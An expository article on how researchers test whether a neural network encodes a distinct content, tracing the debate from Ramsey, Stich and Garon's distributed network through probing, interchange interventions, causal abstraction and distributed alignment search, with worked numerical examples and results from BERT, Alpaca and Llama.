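# When a neural network encodes a distinct content: intervention and causal-abstraction criteria

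## Background: contents, shared weights and interventions

An artificial neural network is a system of simple numerical units joined by connections. Each connection multiplies the number that passes along it by a strength called its weight. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, usually applies another simple operation, and passes on the result. A learning procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network produces the right outputs, and after training the weights stay fixed. Whatever the network has learned is stored in this one set of weights, most of which take part in every computation. No programmer writes a separate entry for each fact or rule.

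It is hard to say what a network represents. The content of an internal state is what the state is about, for example that two shapes are the same. The vehicle is the physical or mathematical state that carries the content. A network could answer questions about shapes correctly even if no part or aspect of it carried "same shape" in particular. A content is distinct, or individually encoded, if it has an identifiable causal role of its own, separable from the roles of the network's other contents. Many researchers now test for distinct contents by changing an internal state and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. Critics answer that a flexible enough search will find such a state in any network, including one that cannot do the task.

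### A network that stores sixteen propositions together

The problem is older than today's networks. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network to sort true propositions from false ones. Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases, which are constants added to the summed inputs of the hidden and output units. The first eight input digits stood for an animal and the last eight for an attribute. For example, "dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111. Ten of the 16 training propositions were true ("Dogs have fur", "Fish have gills") and six were false ("Cats have gills", "Fish have fleas"). Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every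 false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this network with the ordinary practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs. They argued that common sense is committed to propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active. Beliefs are discrete if a person can gain or lose just one, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A belief is semantically interpretable if it is the belief that some particular thing is so. Inspector Clouseau's case illustrates causal activity. He believes that the village hotel has closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler claims to have slept at the hotel and come back on the train,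 so Clouseau could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about which belief he used, and the other may have played no part.

Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of Network A that encoded a single proposition. Every answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which helps to encode many propositions. In older "semantic network" models of memory, each proposition has its own node, so a modeller can delete one without affecting the rest. To sharpen the contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but no identifiable set of differences corresponded to the added proposition. The many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur", which they called a "chaotically disjunctive set", also shared no feature that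 connectionist theory could describe.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs as common sense conceives them do not exist. They took no position on whether memory does work that way. One objection is that a trained network might store propositions separately under some covert scheme. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence across its memory in a way that casual inspection would not reveal, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they had no argument against this possibility and that finding such a scheme would seriously undermine their case, but they left it to the critic to show that one was likely.

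They also rejected two more specific proposals. The first located each proposition in the pattern of activity across the four hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" was (21, 75, 73, 12). They replied that such a pattern exists only while the network is processing the input, whereas a person believes for years that kangaroos are marsupials. The second identified a belief with the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They agreed that dispositions last, but argued that those in such a network are functionally inseparable from one another, so nobody can say that one operated in a given episode and another did not.

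Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that a network's representation of a proposition can have a causal role even if no discrete part of the network stores it. To rule this out, Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that distributed representations have no causal effect, and they did not try. Egan drew a comparison with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a discrete item with a definite effect, although the chemical structure that realises it may have no special standing in biochemistry. On her "minimalist" reading, common-sense psychology includes only the claim that beliefs are internal causes with contents, and no claim about how they are realised. Six-year-olds competently explain what people do by their beliefs, and there is no evidence that they hold any view about cognitive architecture.

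Egan's reply protects belief from the argument, but it requires very little of the network. It leaves open whether Network A holds "Dogs have fur" as a separate item. Her gene example suggests that such a content could have a definite causal role even if its vehicle is spread over many units. Inspecting weights one by one, as Ramsey and colleagues did, would be a poor way to find it.

### Weights, hidden states and directions

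A network with two hidden units shows how a content can have a place of its own without having a unit of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built one that computes "and": its output counts as true only when both inputs are 1. With inputs x1 and x2, the two hidden units and the output take these values, rounded to two places:

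- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
- output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, where a positive number means "true"

The weights are the fixed numbers 0.94, −0.34 and so on (the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, up to sign). The hidden state is the pair of values (h1, h2) that the network computes for one input. For the input (0, 1), the hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is −1.2, which counts as "false". For (1, 1), the hidden state is (0.60, 1.28) and the output is 0.08, which narrowly counts as "true".

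Each hidden unit responds to both inputs, so neither unit stands for one input alone. But each input has its own direction in the space of hidden states. If we plot h1 on the horizontal axis and h2 on the vertical axis, switching the first input from 0 to 1 moves the point 0.94 to the right and 0.34 up, whatever the second input is. Switching the second input moves it 0.34 to the left and 0.94 up. These directions are at right angles to each other, and neither lies along the h1 or h2 axis.

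A hidden state in a large language model is a list of thousands of values, and the space of possible hidden states has one dimension for each value. A content may occupy a line in that space or a subspace, which is a flat region of several dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that concepts in language models generally take this form. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites a growing body of intervention studies in support of it.

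Ramsey and colleagues refused to count hidden states as beliefs because they are transient patterns. Most experiments in the later debate nevertheless intervene on hidden states, so they directly test which contents a network represents separately while it computes, but only indirectly test how the weights store those contents.

### Observing a state and setting it

The most common way to look for a content in a hidden state is to train a second, simple model, called a probe, to predict the content from that state. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a word is a noun, the activations contain information about nouns. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents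 the word.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes an example with known weights, a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its first hidden unit computes i + j, its second i + j + k, and its third k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output copies the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error, but an experimenter could set that unit to any value without changing the output.

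Philosophers of science distinguish between observing that a variable has a certain value and setting it to that value. Probing a network involves only observation, so it cannot separate causes from mere correlates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*, by James Woodward, illustrates the distinction with a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm. But moving the needle by hand, without regard to the weather, does not change the chance of a storm.

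An intervention in Woodward's sense is a "surgical" change. To test whether X causes Y, the change in X has to meet four conditions:

- The intervention alone fixes the value of X and cuts X off from its usual causes.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that brings the intervention about affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It leaves every other cause of Y as it was, apart from those that lie on the path from X to Y.

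A drug trial without a placebo group violates the second condition. Patients may recover because they were treated, even if the drug itself does nothing.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of experiment because the experimenter can stop the computation at a chosen layer, overwrite any activation, and let the computation continue with every weight unchanged. The four conditions hold almost by construction for the overwritten activations, but they do not automatically hold for the contents those activations carry. Much of the later dispute concerns this difference. If the activations carry two contents at once, the output may change because of the one the experimenter was not testing, much as a patient may improve because they expect a pill to work.

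Experiments on language models show that the difference between reading and setting matters in practice. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, at six sizes and eight stages. At every size, from the first copy tested (training step 1,000), a probe picked out the target variable almost perfectly. Xun then pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the answer with that of equally large pushes in random directions. There was no detectable difference in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. The push made the answer worse in four early combinations and better in one. The result covers only simple pushes at a single layer, and Xun allows that more elaborate interventions might succeed.

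Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's hidden state into thousands of candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The model had to judge factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. Removing features on which both the probe and the model's output depended flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many features were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Across five repetitions with fresh samples, the averages were closer together, at 10.5, 5.9 and 1.0 percent. The features that ranked high only for the probe therefore had some effect, but the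 probe's weights were a poor guide to which features drove the answers.

Some researchers defend probing as a first step because it takes little compute and can suggest where to intervene. But a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. A probe may detect something that is only correlated with its target, as word frequency is with part of speech, and later layers may never use the information it finds.

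### Swapping a state between two inputs

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, overwrites a hidden state with a value recorded from another run of the same network. The value comes from a real run because an arbitrary number may put the network in a state that no real input produces. Millière and Buckner give the example of two prompts, one about the capital of France and one about the capital of Germany. The experimenter records the activations from the France prompt, runs the Germany prompt, and replaces one component's activation with the one recorded from the France prompt. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer.

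To learn which information a network encodes, the experimenter needs a prediction from a causal model. Geiger and colleagues (2021) define a causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. A small causal model with named variables can serve as a high-level algorithm, which is a hypothesis about how the network does its task.

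A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab works through the method for a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, keeps the third number separate, and then adds it to S1. The test uses a base input, (1, 3, 5), and a source input, (4, 5, 6).

1. Run the algorithm on the base. S1 is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on the source. S1 is 9 and the output is 15.
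3. Run it on the base again, but with S1 set to its source value, 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on the base while the hidden unit suspected of carrying S1 takes the value it had on the source. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output is 14 as well.

The number 14 is informative because neither input produces it alone. It is the right answer when the first two numbers come from the source and the third comes from the base. One match could be luck, so the experimenter repeats the test over many pairs of inputs. If the algorithm's and the network's outputs match for every pair, the unit plays the same causal role in the network as S1 does in the algorithm. If they also match in these tests for every other variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

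Applied to the adding network with the idle first unit, the test gives a clear negative:

| Hidden unit | What it computes | Value on base (1, 3, 5) | Value on source (4, 5, 6) | Network output after swapping this unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | i + j | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Second | i + j + k | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Third | k | 5 | 6 | 9 |

No single unit yields the predicted value of 14. The network adds perfectly, and i + j can be decoded from it with a probe, but no single unit plays the role that the hypothesis assigns to S1.

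Geiger and colleagues found a similar contrast in a trained network. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many quantifiers and negations. It reached 88 percent accuracy. They then looked for one intermediate content, the logical relation between the object noun phrases of the two sentences. Probes detected it at nearly every location they examined, and correcting for what a probe can learn by itself did not change the result qualitatively. Interchange interventions had the predicted effects at only a few locations, and only on a subset of the examples there. The interventions were the more discriminating test, but they showed only a partial match between BERT and the algorithm.

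However, a negative result depends on which part of the hidden state the experimenter swaps, as the two-unit "and" network shows. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. According to the algorithm, replacing the first input's value with "true" should change the answer from false to true. Swapping the first hidden unit changes the state from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 0.94) and gives an output of −0.26, which is still false, so the prediction fails. Swapping the component of the hidden state along the first input's slanted direction instead changes the state to (0.60, 1.28) and gives an output of 0.08, which is true, as predicted. The network is the same in both tests, but in the first the experimenter assumed that a content must line up with a unit.

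Swaps along directions offer a way to look for the covert scheme that Ramsey and colleagues conceded was possible, in which a content is spread over many units but an experimenter can still change it by itself. In the two-unit network, anyone can work out the right direction from the weights. In a network with thousands of activations per layer, nobody knows the direction beforehand, so the experimenter has to search through very many candidate states for one that behaves as the algorithm predicts. The more candidates the search allows, the less surprising it is that one passes. If an intervention does succeed in changing one content by itself, does that show that the network encodes the content as a separate item?

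## The view that a content is encoded when swapping it has the predicted effect

Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their co-authors hold that a state of a network carries a content if it plays the same causal role in the network as a variable with that content plays in an algorithm. On their view, if an experimenter can swap the state between inputs and get the output the algorithm predicts every time, the experiment has shown what the state is about. Geiger (2023) went further in a conference talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, saying that nearly everything in mechanistic interpretability fits this framework and that probes and visualisations will not identify the mechanisms researchers are looking for.

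### Why causal role should fix content

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from the way psychologists explain success at a task. In the hierarchical equality task, a subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. The correct answer is "yes" for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, because the objects match in both pairs, and also for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling and a frowning face, because they differ in both. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, while other primates and pigeons have not shown success.

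Suppose a three-year-old gets it right. A psychologist might propose that she works out whether the shapes are the same, works out whether the faces have the same expression, and then compares the two results. This proposal credits her with an internal state whose content is roughly "those two faces have the same expression". Geiger and colleagues take the contents of the inputs and outputs for granted and ask how a state in between could come to have that content. They adopt three conditions from earlier work by Harding. A state represents a property in a task if:

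- the state carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to do the task;
- the state can misrepresent the property.

The variable for the faces in the psychologist's algorithm meets all three conditions. Its value depends on whether the expressions match, and the final answer depends on its value. If someone sets it to "different" while both faces are smiling, it misrepresents the faces, and the final answer is also wrong. A probe can test only the first condition, while an interchange intervention also tests the second.

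Geiger and colleagues suggest that a network state inherits the content of the algorithm's variable if it stands in the same causal relations as that variable. This is a functionalist view, on which a state has its content because of its role in a larger system, whatever the state is made of. They do not commit to the stronger claim that content is nothing more than causal role.

The view offers a reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon, who found no part of their Network A that stored a single proposition. According to Geiger and colleagues, the vehicle of a content could be a set of points in the space of possible hidden states, as the philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested, and need not be a part of the network. They do require modular control, which means that an experimenter must be able to set one variable without changing the others, and to set two variables in either order with the same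 result. This is close to what Ramsey and colleagues meant by calling beliefs functionally discrete, although they were concerned with lasting beliefs, not passing hidden states.

Another argument for the view comes from Woodward's account of causal explanation. On this account, explaining an outcome means saying how it would have differed if something else had been different. With an algorithm that matches the network, people can predict in terms they understand how the network's output would have differed if, for example, the two shapes had differed. The experimenter can then check each prediction by making the change.

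The third condition is harder to apply to a real network. Suppose a network matches the algorithm almost perfectly, but one pair of unequal shapes puts it into the state it normally has for equal shapes, and it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents those shapes as the same, but this is true only relative to that algorithm. A second algorithm with the exception built in would match the network exactly, and relative to it the state is not mistaken. Geiger and colleagues accept that the network is in error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm to the more accurate one. They suggest reasons to prefer it, such as that the larger system may tend to correct the answer, or that simpler algorithms may predict better. Their criterion therefore assigns a content only relative to a chosen algorithm, and the swaps alone do not always determine which algorithm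 to choose.

### Exact transformation and constructive abstraction

The current definition of "plays the same causal role" comes from work on the question of when a detailed causal model and a coarse one describe the same system. Researchers have asked this about weather patterns and human brains as well as neural networks. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, trace the answer to two earlier papers. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) introduced the exact transformation, a mapping from the detailed model to the coarse one that respects the effects of interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2019) added a series of restrictions on such mappings, the last of which they called constructive abstraction. Geiger and his co-authors applied that notion to neural networks and used interchange interventions to test for it.

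Let L be the detailed, low-level model (here the network) and H the coarse, high-level model (the algorithm). Write Run(L, i) for the values that all of L's variables take after an intervention i. An exact transformation consists of two maps. The map τ (tau) turns a complete state of L into a complete state of H, and the map ω (omega) turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. For every intervention i to which ω applies, they must satisfy:

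τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

On the left side, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The two results must be the same. Every state and every intervention in H must have at least one counterpart in L, but some states and interventions in L may have no translation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, extended the definition from interventions that fix a variable at a value to interventions that change how a variable is computed. They needed this extension for contents spread over many units.

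An exact transformation can relate the two sets of variables in almost any way, but a constructive abstraction requires one that follows a division of the network into clusters. Each high-level variable X has a cluster of low-level variables, Π_X, and a map, π_X, from the values of that cluster to the values of X. The clusters cannot overlap, and low-level variables that correspond to no high-level variable go into a leftover set. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the maps τ and ω built from the cluster maps form an exact transformation.

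Geiger and colleagues proved that every such abstraction breaks down into three simple operations. Marginalisation removes the leftover variables and links their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge combines each cluster of variables into one. Value merge groups values whose differences don't matter at the higher level, just as "red" covers both crimson and scarlet.

### An equality network worked by hand

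Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small network for the hierarchical equality task. The algorithm takes four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 is defined the same way for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 ("same") if B1 equals B2 and 0 ("different") otherwise. The algorithm is therefore a circuit of three XNOR gates, each of which checks whether two binary values are equal.

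The network has thirteen units: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its only non-linear operation is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The first hidden layer computes:

- H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- H3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and H4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

The second hidden layer computes:

- G1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4)
- G2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
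- G3 = ReLU(H1 + H2) and G4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)

The output is Y = ReLU(G1 + G2 − 0.99·G3 − 0.99·G4). An output of 0 means "same" and a positive output means "different".

The proposed clusters are {H1, H2} for B1 and {H3, H4} for B2. A cluster counts as "same" if its two units have equal values. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. To test the cluster for B1, take the base input (1, 1, 1, 0) and the source input (1, 0, 1, 1), and copy H1 and H2 from the source run into the base run:

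| Run | H1, H2, H3, H4 | G1, G2, G3, G4 | Y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | different | different |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different | different |
| Base with H1 and H2 from the source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same | same |

The network outputs "different" for both inputs when run normally, but "same" after the swap. "Same" is the right answer for an input whose first pair differs, as in the source, and whose second pair differs, as in the base.

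We can check all the other swaps with a little algebra. Let a = H1 + H2 and b = H3 + H4. With binary inputs, a is 1 if the inputs in the first pair differ and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for the second pair. The output is ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), which is 0 when a and b are equal and 0.01 when they differ. The first pair affects the output only through a, so copying its cluster from any source has exactly the same effect as setting B1.

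Neither unit of the cluster is enough by itself. For example, if the source's first pair is (0, 1), then H1 is 0 and H2 is 1. Copying only H1 into the base changes nothing, so the network still answers "different" when the algorithm predicts "same".

The example also shows that the prediction can fail when the swapped values do not come from a real input. H1 and H2 can never both be 1, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. Suppose an experimenter forced both to 1 while the second pair was the same. The two units are equal, so by the rule above the cluster counts as "same" and the answer should be "same". But Y would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "different". The theory avoids such cases by leaving the cluster map undefined for states that no input produces.

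Geiger and colleagues built a larger network of this kind by hand, with eight units per hidden layer and three possible shapes in each position, which makes 81 possible inputs. They used a program to confirm that the network matched the algorithm for all 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and all 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources.

### Alignment maps and interchange intervention accuracy

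In networks that learn from examples, however, training tends to spread each content over many units and to give each unit a part in several contents. Geiger and his co-authors therefore recode the hidden state before dividing it into clusters. This recoding, called an alignment map, has to be invertible, so that every recoded state corresponds to exactly one original state and no information is lost. The simplest example is a rotation of the axes, like the 20-degree turn that separates the two inputs in the small "and" network.

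An invertible recoding describes the same causal system with different variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some recoding from a permitted class. The choice of class matters greatly. Most work permits only rotations or other linear maps, but the definition also allows non-linear ones.

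With a rotation R, swapping a content takes one line of algebra. Let h_base and h_source be the hidden states for the two inputs. Let P keep the coordinates assigned to the content and set the rest to zero, and let Q do the opposite. The new hidden state is:

h_new = R⁻¹(Q(R·h_base) + P(R·h_source))

The experimenter rotates the base and source states, replaces the content's coordinates in the base with those from the source, and rotates the result back. Every unit may change a little, but in the rotated space only the content's coordinates change.

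Large networks almost never match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. For n pairs of a base b and a source s:

IIA = (1/n) · Σ [network's output after the swap on (b, s) = algorithm's output after the swap on (b, s)]

The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to the ordinary rate of agreement between network and algorithm. For a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5. IIA is an average, so a value of 0.9 could mean that occasional swaps fail at random or that swaps always fail for one kind of input. Beckers and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in 2019, based on the largest disagreement over all interventions.

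### Distributed alignment search

In 2023 Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the rotation automatically. Earlier experimenters had picked candidate groups of units by hand and tried them one after another. DAS works as follows:

1. The experimenter writes down an algorithm and picks one or more of its intermediate variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions, k, that each variable may occupy.
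2. A program draws pairs of inputs and uses the algorithm to work out the correct output for each swap. These outputs serve as the training labels.
3. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation. For each pair, it rotates both hidden states, copies k coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and lets the network finish its computation.
4. It measures how far the network's output is from the label, and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference. This is gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, but here the network's own weights stay fixed.
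5. After many repetitions, the experimenter measures IIA on pairs that the search did not use.

To test two variables at once, the experimenter copies each from a different source into its own set of coordinates. The matrix R must be a rotation, so it preserves the distances and angles between hidden states.

Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying every possible choice of 16 units out of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. DAS took 502 seconds on the same problem. It can also find contents that testing every set of units would miss. However, DAS fits its rotation to the predicted outputs during training, so a high IIA on the training pairs partly measures that fit, which is why the last step uses held-out pairs.

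### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a network with three hidden layers, which they trained from scratch on 1.92 million examples of the hierarchical equality task. They represented each object by a random list of numbers. The network scored 100 percent, including on objects that were not in its training data. The experiment bore on an old dispute, because some cognitive scientists had argued that tasks of this kind require a symbolic architecture. The remaining question was whether the network computed the two equalities separately before reaching its answer.

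Geiger and colleagues compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first computes both equalities and then compares them. The second computes only the equality of the first pair as a separate step. The third stores only the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step. For each algorithm, DAS trained on 640,000 combinations of inputs. The table gives the highest IIA for the first hidden layer across several layer sizes and values of k:

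| Method | Both equalities | First equality only | Identity of first object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Best group of neighbouring units | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Choice of units closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The two equalities could therefore be swapped separately in the first hidden layer, but the identity of the first object could not. IIA for both equalities was at most 0.67 in the second layer and close to chance in the third, which would make sense if the network had already combined the two equalities by then. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the combinations on which DAS trained, so they may be somewhat inflated. But with 640,000 combinations and a rotation of at most 32 dimensions, the search had little capacity to memorise individual cases.

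Single units probably failed here for the same reason as in the "and" network: each helped encode both contents. Suppose a variant of the handmade equality network had a hidden layer that stored the sum u = a + b and the difference v = a − b in two units, instead of a and b. Apart from scale, this is a 45-degree rotation. The output ReLU(|v| − 0.99u) gives exactly the same answers as before. In a base input where both pairs differ, u = 2 and v = 0. In a source input where only the second pair differs, u = 1 and v = −1. Swapping the first equality from the source into the base should give the answer "different".

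- Copying only u gives u = 1 and v = 0. The output is 0, which means "same".
- Copying only v gives u = 2 and v = −1. The output is again 0.
- Copying only the direction that corresponds to a gives u = 1 and v = −1. The output is 0.01, which means "different", as predicted.

In the trained network, the rotation that DAS learned did turn most of the axes away from the individual units.

A subspace that passes the swap test for equality might actually encode the two objects, which later layers then compare. To check this, Geiger and colleagues took the subspace they had found for the first equality and searched inside it for the identity of the first object. IIA stayed at about 0.5, so they concluded that the network encodes the relation and not just the objects. The same check gave the opposite result for word relations in a fine-tuned BERT model.

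They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in the small networks. It began to succeed only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, which gave it far more random structure to search. This control supports the result for the small trained network, but suggests that a high IIA is weaker evidence in a very wide one.

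### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca study

Ordinary DAS requires the experimenter to guess k. For a hidden state with 1,024 dimensions, an exhaustive search would mean 1,024 separate runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it comes from the source. For coordinate number j and a variable whose coordinates lie between the boundaries p and q, the weight is:

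m_j = sigmoid((j − p)/β) · sigmoid((q − j)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. Gradient descent can shift p and q gradually. As training proceeds, β shrinks towards 0 and the boundaries sharpen, until each coordinate is either fully swapped or left alone.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that had been trained to follow instructions. The prompt told it to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, for example $1.30 and $8.55, and otherwise to say no. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. Its hidden states had 4,096 dimensions, so the rotation alone had 16.8 million adjustable numbers. The search covered seven layers and the positions in the prompt from the price onwards. Four algorithms competed, each of which would solve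 the task perfectly:

| Algorithm | Content that the swap targets | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | whether it is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | the mid-point between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
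| Bracket identity | the two limits together, as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The boundary algorithms did much better than the other algorithms. The two are compatible because the first is part of the second. IIA can exceed the task accuracy of 0.85 because a swap sometimes replaces a faulty state with a correct one. On prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, IIA for the two-boundary algorithm was still 0.71, which suggests that the model usually made the same comparisons even when its final answer was wrong. In successful runs, each content took up only 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions.

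The more important tests used new prompts. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for prices between $5.49 and $8.49, then used it unchanged for prices between $2.51 and $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. IIA was 0.83 when the prompt had irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". If the rotation had only pushed the output towards particular words, it would probably have failed when the answer words changed.

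A control using the same network design with random weights supports this reading. The untrained network scored close to 0 percent on the task, yet Boundless DAS reached IIAs of up to 69 percent in its first layer. Always giving the most common answer would score 66 percent. Some of the subspaces Boundless DAS found made "yes" and "no" more likely without distinguishing between them, and Wu and colleagues could just as easily find one that favoured the words "dog" and "give". When they repeated the tests with new prompts, IIA for the untrained network fell to 0. They expect very large networks to contain more chance structure of this kind.

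Wu and colleagues say that an IIA of 100 percent would show that the algorithm correctly describes the network's causal structure, but perhaps not that it is the only correct description. They add that a low IIA would not show that the content is absent, because the search covers only rotations and the experimenters may not have thought of the right algorithm.

### Cyclic arithmetic in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to decide between two algorithms that produce the same correct answers. They studied how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so the model might move six steps around a circle of twelve. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and then convert 14 into February.

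Feucht and colleagues ran DAS separately for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month, and did the same for weekdays, hours and plain addition. Each search used 3,584 pairs of prompts for training and 512 for testing, all of them prompts that the model answered correctly. In every task, the crucial step occurred at the last position of the prompt in layer 18, in the layer's feed-forward block (a small network that processes each position separately). The table gives IIA on the test pairs, with the two inputs measured just before this block and the result just after it:

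| Task | Starting item | Amount to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

These subspaces had 8 to 16 dimensions, out of 4,096. After the block, IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, which suggests that the block uses up the inputs to produce the result. In plain addition, the two numbers were much harder to swap separately, even with 16-dimensional subspaces.

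These results don't yet distinguish the two algorithms, since both have a starting month, an amount and a result, but swaps between different tasks do. If the model adds first and converts later, its state after layer 18 should contain the number 14 for both "6+8=" and "six months after August". Feucht and colleagues copied the state from addition prompts into month prompts, and the model named the month that corresponded to the sum about as often as it answered ordinary month questions correctly. When they copied the state from month prompts into addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, and it never named a month.

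The reverse swaps are especially informative because they distinguish sums that lead to the same month. Both 9 and 21 correspond to September, so a model that moved around a circle of twelve could represent them identically, but Llama's outputs after the swap differed for the two sums. The swaps also recovered the correct sum in 63 percent of cases where Llama had answered the month question incorrectly. For example, Llama could not name the month that falls twenty months after October, but when its state from that question was inserted into an addition prompt, the output was often 30, the correct sum of 20 and 10.

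The result for weekdays is less clear-cut. The swaps fit the addition hypothesis only if Monday counts as 5 rather than 1. Feucht and colleagues introduced this shift after seeing the outputs, and they admit they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

The model does contain a circle of months, which probes found at the position of the month's name in every layer. At the last position, where the calculation takes place, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum had appeared. Relying on probes alone would probably have led researchers to favour the wrong algorithm.

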